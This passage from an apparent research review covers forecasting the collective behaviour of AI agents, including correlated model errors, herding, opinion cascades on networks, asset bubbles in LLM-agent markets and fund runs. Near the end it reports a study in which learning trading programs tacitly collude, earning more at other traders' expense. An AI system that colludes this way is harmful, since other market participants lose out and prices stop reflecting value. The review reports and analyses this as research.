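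Spiro's figure is not comparable with the others. It is the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). Forecasters' errors on a question all include the same outcome, so they are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors and each forecaster's picks add 0.04, so the correlation is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86.

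Question difficulty causes a similar problem. Models that all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones have correlated errors, whether or not they reason alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) tests this with 72 models. When it accounts for each question's difficulty, the estimated correlations shrink sharply, and some turn slightly negative.

Fortuna and Bertalanič could separate the two kinds of dependence because they collected about 350 answers from each of 15 models to each of 529 questions. On a given question, copies of the same model gave answers that varied independently around that model's usual answer. But the usual answer was often wrong, and this error accounted for about 91% of the variance across questions, so averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by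 at least 74%.

The same agents can be independent or highly correlated, depending on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who has already seen a model answer a particular question many times can predict the average of another 30 answers very well, but a forecaster who has never seen the question can't, and asking 30 copies instead of one hardly helps.

### Mixing models and letting them interact

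Mixing different models lowers the correlation, though usually not to zero. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), the best team of five forecasts for 113 real events came from four different models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts resembled the others least. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 because each could largely replace the other.

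*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. That comparison used only 31 questions, so it could have missed a fairly large difference. Adding more models is not always best. In *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), three models chosen because they reason differently beat a vote among 25.

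Models can differ in their average behaviour and still have correlated errors. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave three popular models an investor questionnaire 100 times each, and their average answers were mostly different. A cautious model and a bold one may hold different amounts of shares, but if both sell after the same headline, their trades are correlated. Markets that mix models can also be harder to study, since they may end differently from one run to the next, as a later section describes.

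Interaction can add correlation between agents. All 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) moved away from their independent judgments when they could see other agents' recommendations. Similarly, three rounds of debate on the numerical estimates above reduced the disagreement within a team by 93% but left the shared error on each question almost unchanged, so the agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

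Market rules can weaken an initial consensus. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports extreme agreement among LLM agents on the first day of a simulated freight market. Whether that agreement lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded.

### A model of AI-managed wealth

If many investors took advice from a few AI models, they might all sell at once because their views were correlated. This worry is natural given Meng and Chen's finding that fund portfolios have grown more alike. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates such a market. Software agents manage clients' holdings of 20 US shares, and the agents' trades move prices according to the square-root law. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Some of the simulation's inputs are measured and others are assumed.

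| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share returns before the agents' effect | Blocks of real daily returns, 1990–2022 | Market data |
| Market share of the largest AI provider | 80.5% | Worldwide chatbot use |
| Correlation between different providers' views | 0.48 | Ross and colleagues |
| Part of a view that is personal to the client | 40% | Assumption |
| Clients whose agents sell when volatility rises | 50% | Assumption |
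| Clients whose agents sell after large losses | 30% | Assumption |
| Share of the market that AI agents manage | 5%, varied from 1% to 15% | Scenario |

With these provider shares, two randomly chosen clients use the same provider with probability 0.66. The correlation between their views is therefore

(1 − 0.4) × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

so even millions of clients have the diversity of about two independent investors. If the market were split evenly among a very large number of providers, the figure would rise only to 3.5. It depends heavily on the assumed 40%, however. If views had no personal part, the clients would be worth 1.2 independent investors, and if the personal part were 80%, they would be worth about 6.

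In the simulations, such similar views caused crowding in particular shares but not market-wide selling. An agent that dislikes one share usually sells it to buy another, so shared views had little effect on the market as a whole. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones left the risk of market-wide selling essentially unchanged.

The selling came mainly from the automatic rules, especially those that cut holdings when volatility rises, as the volatility-targeting funds described earlier do. Kohli measured the risk as the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trading that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Giving clients' rules different settings roughly halved the risk. Overall volatility barely changed even at 15%, so someone watching only volatility would probably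 have missed the danger.

Provider diversity helped when a single provider failed. False information that reached only the largest provider's clients pushed the market down by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the affected provider was one of ten equal ones. When it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% under both arrangements of providers.

Kohli also tested whether an observer could forecast the risk without seeing any individual client's trades. The forecast combined the variability of the agents' total order flow with market volatility and an estimate of price impact. Across 80 simulated economies not used to fit it, data from the first half of each run predicted the risk in the second half with an R-squared of 0.56. Provider concentration had no predictive value (−0.01), and the correlation of views had little (0.12).

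All 80 economies came from the same model, so this result does not show how well the forecast would work in a real market. In particular, the model has no traders who anticipate the agents' selling. Such traders could soften a fall by buying when the agents sell, or make it happen sooner by selling first.

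## Predicting a group of AI agents from the responses of one

Kohli's forecast of selling risk needed trading data from half a run of the whole population. With LLM agents, a forecaster can start before the population exists. The forecaster describes a situation to a single agent, records what it does, and repeats the query until the frequency of each action gives a good estimate of its probability. After 200 queries, the standard error of each estimate is at most 3.5 percentage points. The forecaster then calculates how a group of agents with those probabilities would behave.

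Predicting a group from one member's responses rarely works with people, because they remember earlier questions and may act differently in a laboratory. An LLM agent without memory answers the 200th query under the same conditions as the first. The group prediction is usually a mean-field calculation, which replaces an agent's many interactions with its response to an average over the population or over its neighbours.

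### Majority-following

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked whether LLM agents can agree on an arbitrary choice without outside influence. Each agent sees the others' current opinions and picks one of two options. Let m be the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is then close to

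P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, m is 0.2. An agent joins the majority with probability 55% when β is 0.5 and 77% when β is 3.

In a large group, the new value of m after every agent has chosen again is tanh(βm). Applying this formula repeatedly predicts m after each later round. From a split of 55 to 45 (m = 0.1), a group with β = 0.8 moves to 0.080, then 0.064, and eventually to an even split. With β = 1.5, it moves to 0.149, 0.220 and 0.318, and settles at 0.859, where about 93% of agents agree. A slight majority grows only if β is above 1, because tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm when m is small.

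If the group starts evenly split and neither option has a built-in appeal, chance decides which one wins. A forecaster who knows that β is 1.5 can predict that 93% of agents will settle on the same option, but not which option, much as a volatility forecast gives the size of a price move but not its direction.

The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that the voter model also matches some groups of LLM agents. In this model, an agent copies the opinion of another agent chosen at random, so the expected share of each opinion never changes. The group eventually becomes unanimous, but an opinion that 70% of agents hold at the start has a 30% chance of losing.

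De Marzo and colleagues found that β falls as the group grows, so each model has a critical group size above which agreement becomes practically impossible. This size rose exponentially with the model's language ability. For the most advanced models they tested, it exceeded the 150 to 300 people typical of informal human groups.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, repeated the measurement on six models. For GPT-4o, β declined with group size and implied a critical size of about 900. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, it did not decline. The decline affected only narrow majorities, and all the models followed a 75–25 majority at every group size. When Itkin added the exact count of each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's decline disappeared, which suggests that the limit came from reading a long list of opinions. However, GPT-4o could identify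 the more common opinion equally well at every size, so it may have been able to read the list but failed to do so reliably when choosing its own opinion.

### Why the number of contacts matters

On a social network, agents see only their own contacts, and some have many more than others. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that all ran Mistral 7B, a small open model. A few agents started by sharing a political post. Each time another of an agent's contacts shared it, the agent received a prompt with the number of contacts who had shared it so far and answered whether it would share the post too. The simulations used four posts and three kinds of network. Agents averaged two contacts in the first kind and five in the second. In the third, most had three to five, but a few hubs had far more, up to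 155.

To predict how far a post would spread, they measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have. They put each combination to the model 200 times, which took about two million queries per post. An agent that declines gets another chance when the next contact shares, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

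If the three probabilities are 10%, 20% and 40%, for example, the agent will have shared with probability 57% by the third contact.

A simple case shows how these probabilities determine the outcome for the network. Suppose everyone has five contacts, and F is 5% with one sharing contact, 50% with two, 90% with three and 100% with four or five. If a fraction s of the agents start the post, the probability q that a given contact ends up sharing it satisfies

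q = s + (1 − s) × (average of F over that contact's other four contacts)

where each of those four shares with probability q. Starting from q = 0 and repeating the calculation gives the answer. When 9% of agents start the post, it reaches 26% of the network. When 10% start it, it reaches almost everyone. The tipping point is about 9.4%, and near it a small error in the measured probabilities can change the forecast completely.

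Baumann and Starnini's predictions closely matched the full simulations on all three kinds of network, including the tipping points. The predictions failed when they used only the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, because that gives the same probability to an agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 and an agent with 20 out of 100. In fact, the first agent shared the post with a probability of at most 1%, and the second with a probability between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

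On the network with hubs, the resulting errors in forecasting the final reach were 17 to 38 percentage points of the population, averaged over different numbers of starting agents. Only 11% of agents on that network had ten or more contacts, but responses measured for such agents made up 94% of the average, so the typical agent seemed much more likely to share than it was. Weighting each response by the number of agents it applied to did not remove the error.

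For one post the error went the other way, so no single correction could fix both kinds of error. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about the right to own a gun, the agent shared it 82% of the time, while the averaged response gave 45%. On the sparsest network, the forecast therefore missed a cascade that spread the post from fewer than 2% of agents to about 73%.

Baumann and Starnini point out that the match with the full simulations was to be expected, because their agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two counts. However, the post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than its measured response implied, and on two of the networks the averaged response came closer to the real result. This is puzzling because the measurement and the simulations used the same model and the same prompts, so they should have agreed.

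### A rule borrowed from magnetism

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had more to respond to. Each of 32 agents had a description of a person or a solved mathematics problem as its background, and friendly or unfriendly ties to some of the others. The group considered a political statement or a mathematics question with two possible answers. In each of eight rounds, the agents sent their contacts a short message giving their opinion and a reason for it, then reconsidered. The researchers ran 9,600 communities, using four models, 60 questions, ten networks and four repeats of each combination.

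Their forecasting rule comes from the Ising model of magnetism, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours but heat makes it flip at random. An agent's next opinion is +1 with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h = aF + bU + g

F is the sum of the current opinions of the agent's friendly contacts, each +1 or −1, and U is the same sum for unfriendly contacts. g is the agent's own leaning, which the researchers estimated from its background and the question. Their version of the rule has three coefficients for social influence, but it is equivalent to this one, which has two. They estimated the coefficients from opinion changes in groups, whereas Baumann and Starnini queried an isolated agent.

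For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, the weight on friendly contacts (a) was 3.00 and the weight on unfriendly contacts (b) was −0.47. If an agent has no leaning and its friendly contacts favour a statement by one vote, it has a 95% probability of agreeing. If one unfriendly contact also agrees, the probability drops only to 93%. Friendly contacts had more influence than unfriendly ones in all four models, which helps explain why groups moved towards consensus more than towards two opposing camps.

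The table gives the rule's accuracy on questions and random networks not used to fit it, averaged over the four models and both kinds of question. Agents rarely switch opinions, so El and colleagues scored switches and non-switches separately for each opinion and averaged the four results. A rule that never predicts a switch scores 50% for the next round.

| Forecasting rule | Next round | Whole run, from the first opinions |
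|---|---|---|
| Agents keep their opinion | 50% | 60% |
| Agents follow only their own leaning | 51% | 51% |
| Agents respond to the average of the whole group | 65% | 61% |
| Unfriendly contacts push as hard as friendly ones pull | 60% | 56% |
| Friendly and unfriendly contacts have separate strengths | 81% | 68% |

The best rule leads clearly in predicting the next round but by less over a whole run. For Gemma on mathematics questions, it scored 68.4% over the run, while the rule based on the group average scored 68.3%.

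It did better at predicting how often each kind of group outcome occurred. El and colleagues sorted the communities into five categories: those that began with a clear majority and kept it, lost it or switched to the opposite one, and those that began split and stayed split or converged. The predicted shares of these categories differed from the actual shares by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics, and the largest gap was about 10 points.

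The category a particular group will end up in is harder to forecast. Repeated runs with the same backgrounds, question and network often ended in different categories, because the models' answers are partly random. The rule also predicted that too many agents would keep switching back and forth, but these errors mostly cancelled out in the group outcomes.

Most of these results come from GPT-4o-mini and three models with under ten billion parameters. In a further test, groups of 64 agents were split equally between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A rule fitted to those groups scored 80% to 82% when predicting the next round and 67% to 70% when predicting a whole run, so the approach is not limited to small models.

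### Better predictions of agents, worse predictions of the group

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tested whether a rule that predicts each agent's next opinion more accurately also predicts the group more accurately, using 9,455 of El and colleagues' runs. The study used its own simpler rules, which left out the agents' backgrounds and the content of the question, so it does not directly test the original model.

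The clearest reversal came from Llama 3.1 8B on political statements, with new questions and a new kind of network. Log loss measures how much probability a forecast gave to the opinions agents went on to hold, and lower is better. Group error is the average gap between the predicted and actual mean opinion, where opinions range from −1 to +1.

| What the rule uses | Log loss for one agent's next opinion | Group error over eight rounds |
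|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions and the round | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The same, plus the group's mean opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The same, plus the opinions of its contacts | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Each addition improved the forecast for individuals but worsened it for the group. An error of 0.531 means the predicted share of agents in favour was off by about 27 percentage points.

This can happen because mistakes about individuals may cancel out in the group average. Suppose four of 32 agents switch from disagreeing to agreeing, and four others switch the other way. A forecaster who predicts no switches is wrong about eight agents but right about the average. Another who predicts only the first four switches is wrong about four agents, but predicts an average that is 0.25 too high.

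Errors can also feed on themselves. When a researcher tests a rule one round at a time, it receives the agents' actual opinions before each prediction. Over a whole run, the rule has to use its own earlier predictions. Suppose it adds a new error of ε to the group average each round, and an error already present is multiplied by L in the next round. After T rounds, the total error is

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

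With ε = 0.02 and T = 8, this comes to 0.11 if L is 0.9 and 0.23 if L is 1.1. A rule that uses the opinions of the group or an agent's contacts can have a high L, because if it wrongly predicts that some agents will agree, it then predicts that others will join them. A rule that ignores other agents has no such feedback.

Itkin chose the Llama example after seeing the results because it showed a clear reversal. Across all the models, information about contacts improved one-round predictions in all 16 settings and, on average, reduced the group error on new questions. When both the questions and the networks were new, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether group predictions improved on average.

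A second reversal appeared in a test on 20 statements, where adding agents' past opinions to a rule improved its predictions of individual Gemma agents but worsened its group forecasts. When Itkin repeated the comparison on 24 more statements with the analysis fixed in advance, the group forecasts were no longer clearly worse. It is therefore well established that accuracy about individuals does not guarantee accuracy about the group, but how often the two conflict is not.

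The same test gives forecasters a reason to try a very simple model first. After watching three rounds of a group of Qwen agents, Itkin estimated just two numbers, the probability that an agent that agrees now will agree in the next round and the same probability for an agent that disagrees now. Over the next three rounds, a network rule fitted to the same data had almost 11 times the squared error of this two-number model.

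### What each agent sees

Whether adding agents makes a group easier to forecast depends largely on what the agents respond to. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin replaced LLM agents with simple statistical rules fitted to their answers, for a few dollars, and simulated societies of different sizes. Each forecast was an average agent's response to the correct signal.

If all agents see the same number, such as the inflation rate, and otherwise act independently, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as it did for the independent traders in the first section.

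If agents instead belong to communities that each see their own distorted version of the signal, the error stops shrinking as the communities gain members, because members of a community make the same mistake. This is the variance floor from the previous section. Adding communities still reduces the error, and with a roughly linear response, going from 5 to 80 cuts it to about a quarter. A forecaster who knows what each community sees can remove most of the error by modelling the communities separately.

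Private errors, which differ from agent to agent, usually cancel out in a large group. They cause a lasting forecast error only if the agents' response to the signal is nonlinear. Suppose an agent works with probability 95% when it reads a price signal correctly, 97% when it reads it as higher than it is and 85% when it reads it as lower. If half the agents err in each direction, an average of 91% will work, however large the group, while a forecast based on the correct signal would be 95%.

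Both cases appeared in rules that Itkin fitted to DeepSeek's decisions about work and spending. The spending response was nearly straight, and its error kept falling as the population grew. The work response was strongly curved, and its error stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200. Itkin had predicted that this error would keep falling, and only afterwards explained why it did not.

The main pattern held for 12 of 13 sets of answers from models made by five companies. However, the populations in these tests consisted of the fitted rules, so the results show what would happen if agents kept to the measured response, not whether a full population of LLM agents would do so.

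On a social platform, the recommendation system largely determines which case applies. A ranking that everyone sees gives all agents the same signal, while personalised feeds can divide them into communities. If each agent responds to its own contacts, as in Baumann and Starnini's networks, the forecaster needs to know both the average and the network.

### A law that coin tosses reproduce

Before forecasting a group's behaviour, it is worth checking whether that behaviour depends on the agents at all. Itkin checked this in EconAgent, a well-known simulated economy in which LLM agents decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Its creators reported that it reproduced two patterns found in real economies. Under Okun's law, output falls as unemployment rises, and the correlation in EconAgent was −0.918. Under the Phillips curve, inflation is lower when unemployment is higher,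 and the correlation was −0.619.

Itkin's screen replaces the LLM agents with a random rule under which each simulated person works with probability one half, whatever is happening in the economy. Under this rule, the correlation for Okun's law was −0.998, stronger than with LLM agents. The program calculates output almost entirely from the number of people working, so output has to fall when unemployment rises. Like Sharpe's arithmetic, the relation is an accounting identity. It gives a reliable forecast, but it is not evidence that LLM agents behave like people.

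The Phillips curve is different, because in EconAgent employment has no direct effect on wages. The curve appeared when agents were more willing to work as prices rose, and vanished when Itkin removed that tendency. Rules fitted to DeepSeek's answers gave a correlation of −0.73 with a prompt to reason first and −0.43 without one. With a more dramatic description of inflation and no reasoning, it was about zero. A forecaster would therefore have to repeat the measurement after any change to the prompt, and probably after any change of model.

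### Agents that compete

Apart from the simulated economy, most of this evidence comes from agents that share posts or form opinions. Unlike traders, these agents gain nothing by guessing what the others will do. The runs were also short. El and colleagues' runs lasted eight rounds, and in Baumann and Starnini's, posts stopped spreading once no new agent shared them.

Itkin's preprint includes a task in which agents benefit from avoiding each other. Simulated commuters choose between two routes each day, and a route becomes slower as more of them take it. When 16 commuters followed a two-parameter rule fitted to DeepSeek's choices, their average travel time came within 5% of the time at equilibrium, where nobody could save time by switching. But the commuters reacted to their own past travel times and did not try to predict each other.

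A test with trading decisions was less successful. Itkin fitted a simple trader to the choices of DeepSeek and GPT-4o and put many copies of it in a basic simulated market. The returns had no heavy tails until Itkin made orders move the price more. The heavy tails depended on both how the agents trade and how the market responds, and the queries had measured only the first.

Competition also gives agents a reason to change the response the forecaster has measured. Suppose 100 LLM agents each go to the El Farol bar with probability 90% if fewer than 60 came last week and 10% otherwise. The mean-field prediction is that attendance will alternate between about 90 and 10. An agent that remembers a few weeks could notice this and do better by staying home after a quiet week. If many agents did so, the alternation would end and the forecast would fail.

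To allow for this, the forecaster would have to measure responses to whole histories instead of a single week. If each week is either crowded or quiet, ten weeks can form 1,024 histories, and 200 queries for each would total about 205,000. Even then, the measurements would hold only while the agents kept responding to those histories in the same way.

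## Simulated markets of AI traders

A forecaster who wants to know how AI traders affect each other can put them in a simulated market and run it many times. An outcome that occurs in nearly every run is forecastable even if no single trade is. When outcomes vary, the forecaster can estimate how often each one occurs, given enough runs. Ross and colleagues ran each of their simulated markets at most five times, too few to estimate these frequencies, but other experiments have used up to 50 runs.

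### Bubbles in markets of one model

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) repeated a laboratory experiment from 2008 with LLM agents in place of people. Six agents forecast the price of one asset for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. The agents' forecasts of the next price determine the current one:

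price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

Subtracting 60 from both sides gives a simpler form:

price − 60 = (average forecast − 60)/1.05

If all six agents forecast 100, the price is 98.1, so a forecast they all share turns out nearly correct. The division by 1.05 pulls the price slowly back towards 60 unless the forecasts keep rising. Agents know the dividend, the interest rate and past prices, but the instructions do not give them the formula or the other agents' forecasts. They earn 1,300 points for a perfect forecast and nothing for one that misses by more than 7. Forecasts cannot exceed 1,000, but agents learn of this limit only when they try to exceed it.

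Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in a market with copies of itself. They counted it as a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. The table gives results for seven of the models and for the people in the original experiment.

| Traders | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods from start of bubble to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 |
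| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 95 | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | – |
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 |

Four of the 15 models produced a bubble in every run, ten never did, and Qwen3-32B produced one in some runs but not others. Prices in the OLMO-Think markets rose almost to 955, the maximum the formula allows. Copies of the same model usually predicted different next prices, but these differences did not change whether a bubble formed.

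Seven of the models had only six runs each. Even when all six ended the same way, the chance of a different result in the next run could still be almost 40%, so some of these models may be less consistent than they seem. This is hardly a concern for Gemini 3 Flash, whose agents forecast exactly 60 every time.

Standard theory would not have predicted these bubbles. If traders have rational expectations, meaning they understand the market and forecast without bias, the price either stays at 60 or moves away from it, with the gap growing by 5% each period. At that rate, a gap of 10 would take about 91 periods to reach 850. The bubbles in Qwen3-14B's markets peaked in fewer than seven periods because the agents extrapolated recent rises.

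Saxena and colleagues found bubbles mostly among models of middling ability. The weakest models extrapolated too simply to start one, and some of the strongest worked out the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) had found that older models were less prone to bubbles than people, but that evidently does not hold for every model.

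Some models may have recognised the experiment, which makes the calm markets somewhat weaker evidence of how the same models would trade an unfamiliar asset. When asked directly, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could identify the experiment and its main result, and Gemini sometimes mentioned the price formula, which was not in its instructions. None of the models could report how high prices rose in the original bubbles.

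### When different models share a market

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. When each model had traded only with its own copies, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had stayed at or near 60, and R1-Llama and Gemma had made biased forecasts without forming bubbles. The researchers ran the mixed market 50 times, changing only the random seed.

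| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with most of the volatility in the first half | 30% |
| Bubble, after a fairly calm first half | 12% |
| Bubble, with volatility throughout | 10% |
| No bubble, but a volatile price | 18% |
| No bubble, and a price close to 60 | 30% |

Bubbles formed in 52% of runs, although only two of the six agents came from models that produced bubbles on their own. This probably happened because the other agents adapted. Suppose two trend-followers forecast 90 and the other four agents forecast 60. The average forecast is 70 and the price is 69.5, so the agents who forecast 60 miss by more than 7 and earn nothing. If two of them switch to 90, the price rises to 79 and the remaining two miss by even more. If everyone switches, the price reaches 88.6, and the trend-followers can extrapolate from there.

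If the trend-followers had started at 75, the price would be only 64.8, and an agent forecasting 60 would still earn about 700 points. It would have less reason to switch, and its forecasts would hold the price down. Small random differences in early forecasts could therefore determine whether a bubble forms.

The size of the bubbles shows that some agents did switch. If Gemini and GPT-5 Mini had forecast 60 throughout, the price could not have risen above about 657, even with the other four all forecasting 1,000, but actual prices went well above that.

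To observe the switching more closely, Saxena and colleagues placed one Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60 and switched to following the trend when those forecasts earned them little. Every run had a bubble, but its shape depended on the sixth agent.

| Sixth agent | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve after the peak | Sixth agent's average earnings per period |
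|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 |

Gemini's written explanations included guesses about what the other agents would forecast. This reasoning probably helped it earn more, but it also made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini mixed the trend with the fundamental value for longer, which slowed the rise.

These results show that predicting a group from one agent's responses can mislead. A forecaster who had watched Gemini only among its own copies would have concluded that it always forecasts 60, because the price in that market never moves away from 60. The forecaster would also need to measure how Gemini responds to other prices.

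A forecaster can still estimate how often bubbles form in the mixed market. They formed in 52% of the 50 runs, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A calm start lowers the risk, but between 20% and 29% of the runs with a calm first half had a bubble later. The exact share depends on how many of the volatile runs without a bubble were calm at first. These figures apply to one combination of six models. Other mixtures can be much more consistent, as the markets with five Qwen agents were.

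### Withdrawals from a fund

Investors in a mutual fund also have to guess what others will do, because heavy withdrawals can leave less money for those who stay. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play a simplified version of this problem. Each agent decides whether to redeem its shares, or sell them back to the fund. If economic fundamentals are very weak, the fund fails whatever the agents do, and if fundamentals are strong enough, it survives even if everyone redeems. In between, an agent does best to stay if the others stay and to redeem if they redeem.

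The researchers compared LLM agents with agents that use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, and moves the estimate part of the way towards each new payoff:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (payoff − old estimate)

where a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), their article for the European Central Bank, reports that all the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when fundamentals were strong enough to make this unnecessary. They trace this to the hot stove effect, in which one bad experience stops a learner from trying an action again.

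Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 with 80% probability and nothing if the fund defaults. Staying is worth 1.2 on average. If an agent has learned this value and its learning rate is 0.3, a single default cuts its estimate to 0.84. Redeeming now looks better, so the agent redeems and gets no new information about staying. Its mistaken estimate can last until it tries staying again.

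The LLM agents never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. When fundamentals were middling, some redeemed and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Anand and colleagues used another language model to classify the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents held different beliefs about what the others would do. The instructions gave no basis for choosing between the two equilibria, so either belief was reasonable. As fundamentals improved, more agents expected the others to stay and fewer redeemed.

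The researchers call this behaviour unpredictable, but an observer may still be able to forecast the total. Suppose each investor independently redeems with probability 40% and the fund fails if more than half do. With ten investors, it fails about 17% of the time. With 1,000, it practically never fails, although nobody can predict which investors will redeem. But if the probability of redeeming is close to 50%, the fund's survival remains uncertain even with many investors.

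The LLM agents behaved more alike when each received a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of the fundamentals. For example, if the true value is 60, the estimates have a standard deviation of 5, and agents redeem when their estimate is below 50, about 98% of them will stay. The estimate gives each agent a reason to choose one action, and because the errors are small, most agents choose the same one. The estimates had no such effect on the Q-learning agents, whose choices depended on their past payoffs.

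An observer who knew only that "AI investors" held the fund could not have forecast either result. The Q-learning agents' total was easy to predict for anyone who knew their learning method. Forecasting the LLM agents' result also required knowing the fundamentals and what information each agent had. Such results describe simplified games, and *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies coordination failures in other simulated settings, states that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

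### Learning traders that settle into collusion

Trial-and-error learning can also help traders at the expense of everyone else. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that use Q-learning and have information about an asset's value. They trade alongside others who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, and a market maker adjusts the price to the orders. Although the informed traders had no agreement and could not communicate, they learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, and earned higher profits as a result.

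In a simplified market, two traders know that a share is worth 12 more than its current price. Each share they buy raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price.

| Units bought by A | Units bought by B | Rise in price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

The competitive outcome is four units each, because neither trader can then gain by changing its order alone. Both do better with three units each, but each could then gain by buying more on its own. Collusion therefore requires something that stops the traders from doing so.

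Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs can come to collude. When there is little other trading, an unusually large price move is a sign that somebody has bought too much. The programs learn to respond with large orders, which makes cheating unprofitable. When other trading is heavy, prices are too noisy to reveal cheating, but collusion can result from a learning error. A large order sometimes coincides with an unlucky price move and loses money. The program then undervalues large orders and seldom tries them again, much like the investors who stopped holding the fund after a default.

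Anand and colleagues stress that the colluding traders all profit from their restraint, whereas the fund investors harm themselves by redeeming together. Someone who knows how the programs learn can forecast both groups fairly easily. In the example, a forecaster who assumed ordinary competition would expect the price to rise by 8 of the 12 units of hidden value, but under collusion it rises by only 6.

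### LLM agents in crowding games

Agents can earn more by agreeing with the majority in a market with positive feedback, but crowding games reverse this incentive. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed LLM agents in a version of Arthur's bar problem where they could move around a simulated space. The agents did not completely solve the attendance problem. Social reasons for going out influenced their choices along with the bar's 60% capacity limit, so a forecast based only on capacity would have missed part of their behaviour.

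The traffic game that Itkin tested with DeepSeek comes from LLMTraveler, an earlier simulation with LLM commuters. In LLMTraveler, average travel times for most models came within 10% of equilibrium, and GPT-4o's was 1.33% above it, while individual commuters kept changing routes.

Itkin's fitted rule helps explain how the average can be stable while individuals are not. The probability that a commuter switches routes is

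P = 1/(1 + e^(−0.4d))

where d is how much slower the commuter's own route has recently been. If the other route has been faster by 5 units of time, the commuter switches with probability 88%. If the two routes have been equally fast, the probability is 50%. At equilibrium, then, predicting whether a particular commuter will switch is no easier than calling a coin toss. The original LLMTraveler agents were more inclined to stay on the same route, so this randomness may be particular to DeepSeek. In Itkin's simulations, the gap between average and equilibrium travel time shrank as the number of commuters grew.

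AI agents, like people in laboratory experiments, seem to be affected by whether an action becomes more or less attractive as others take it. Saxena and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell apart markets with positive and negative feedback, although copies of the same model differed little from each other.

### Do LLM traders produce realistic volatility?

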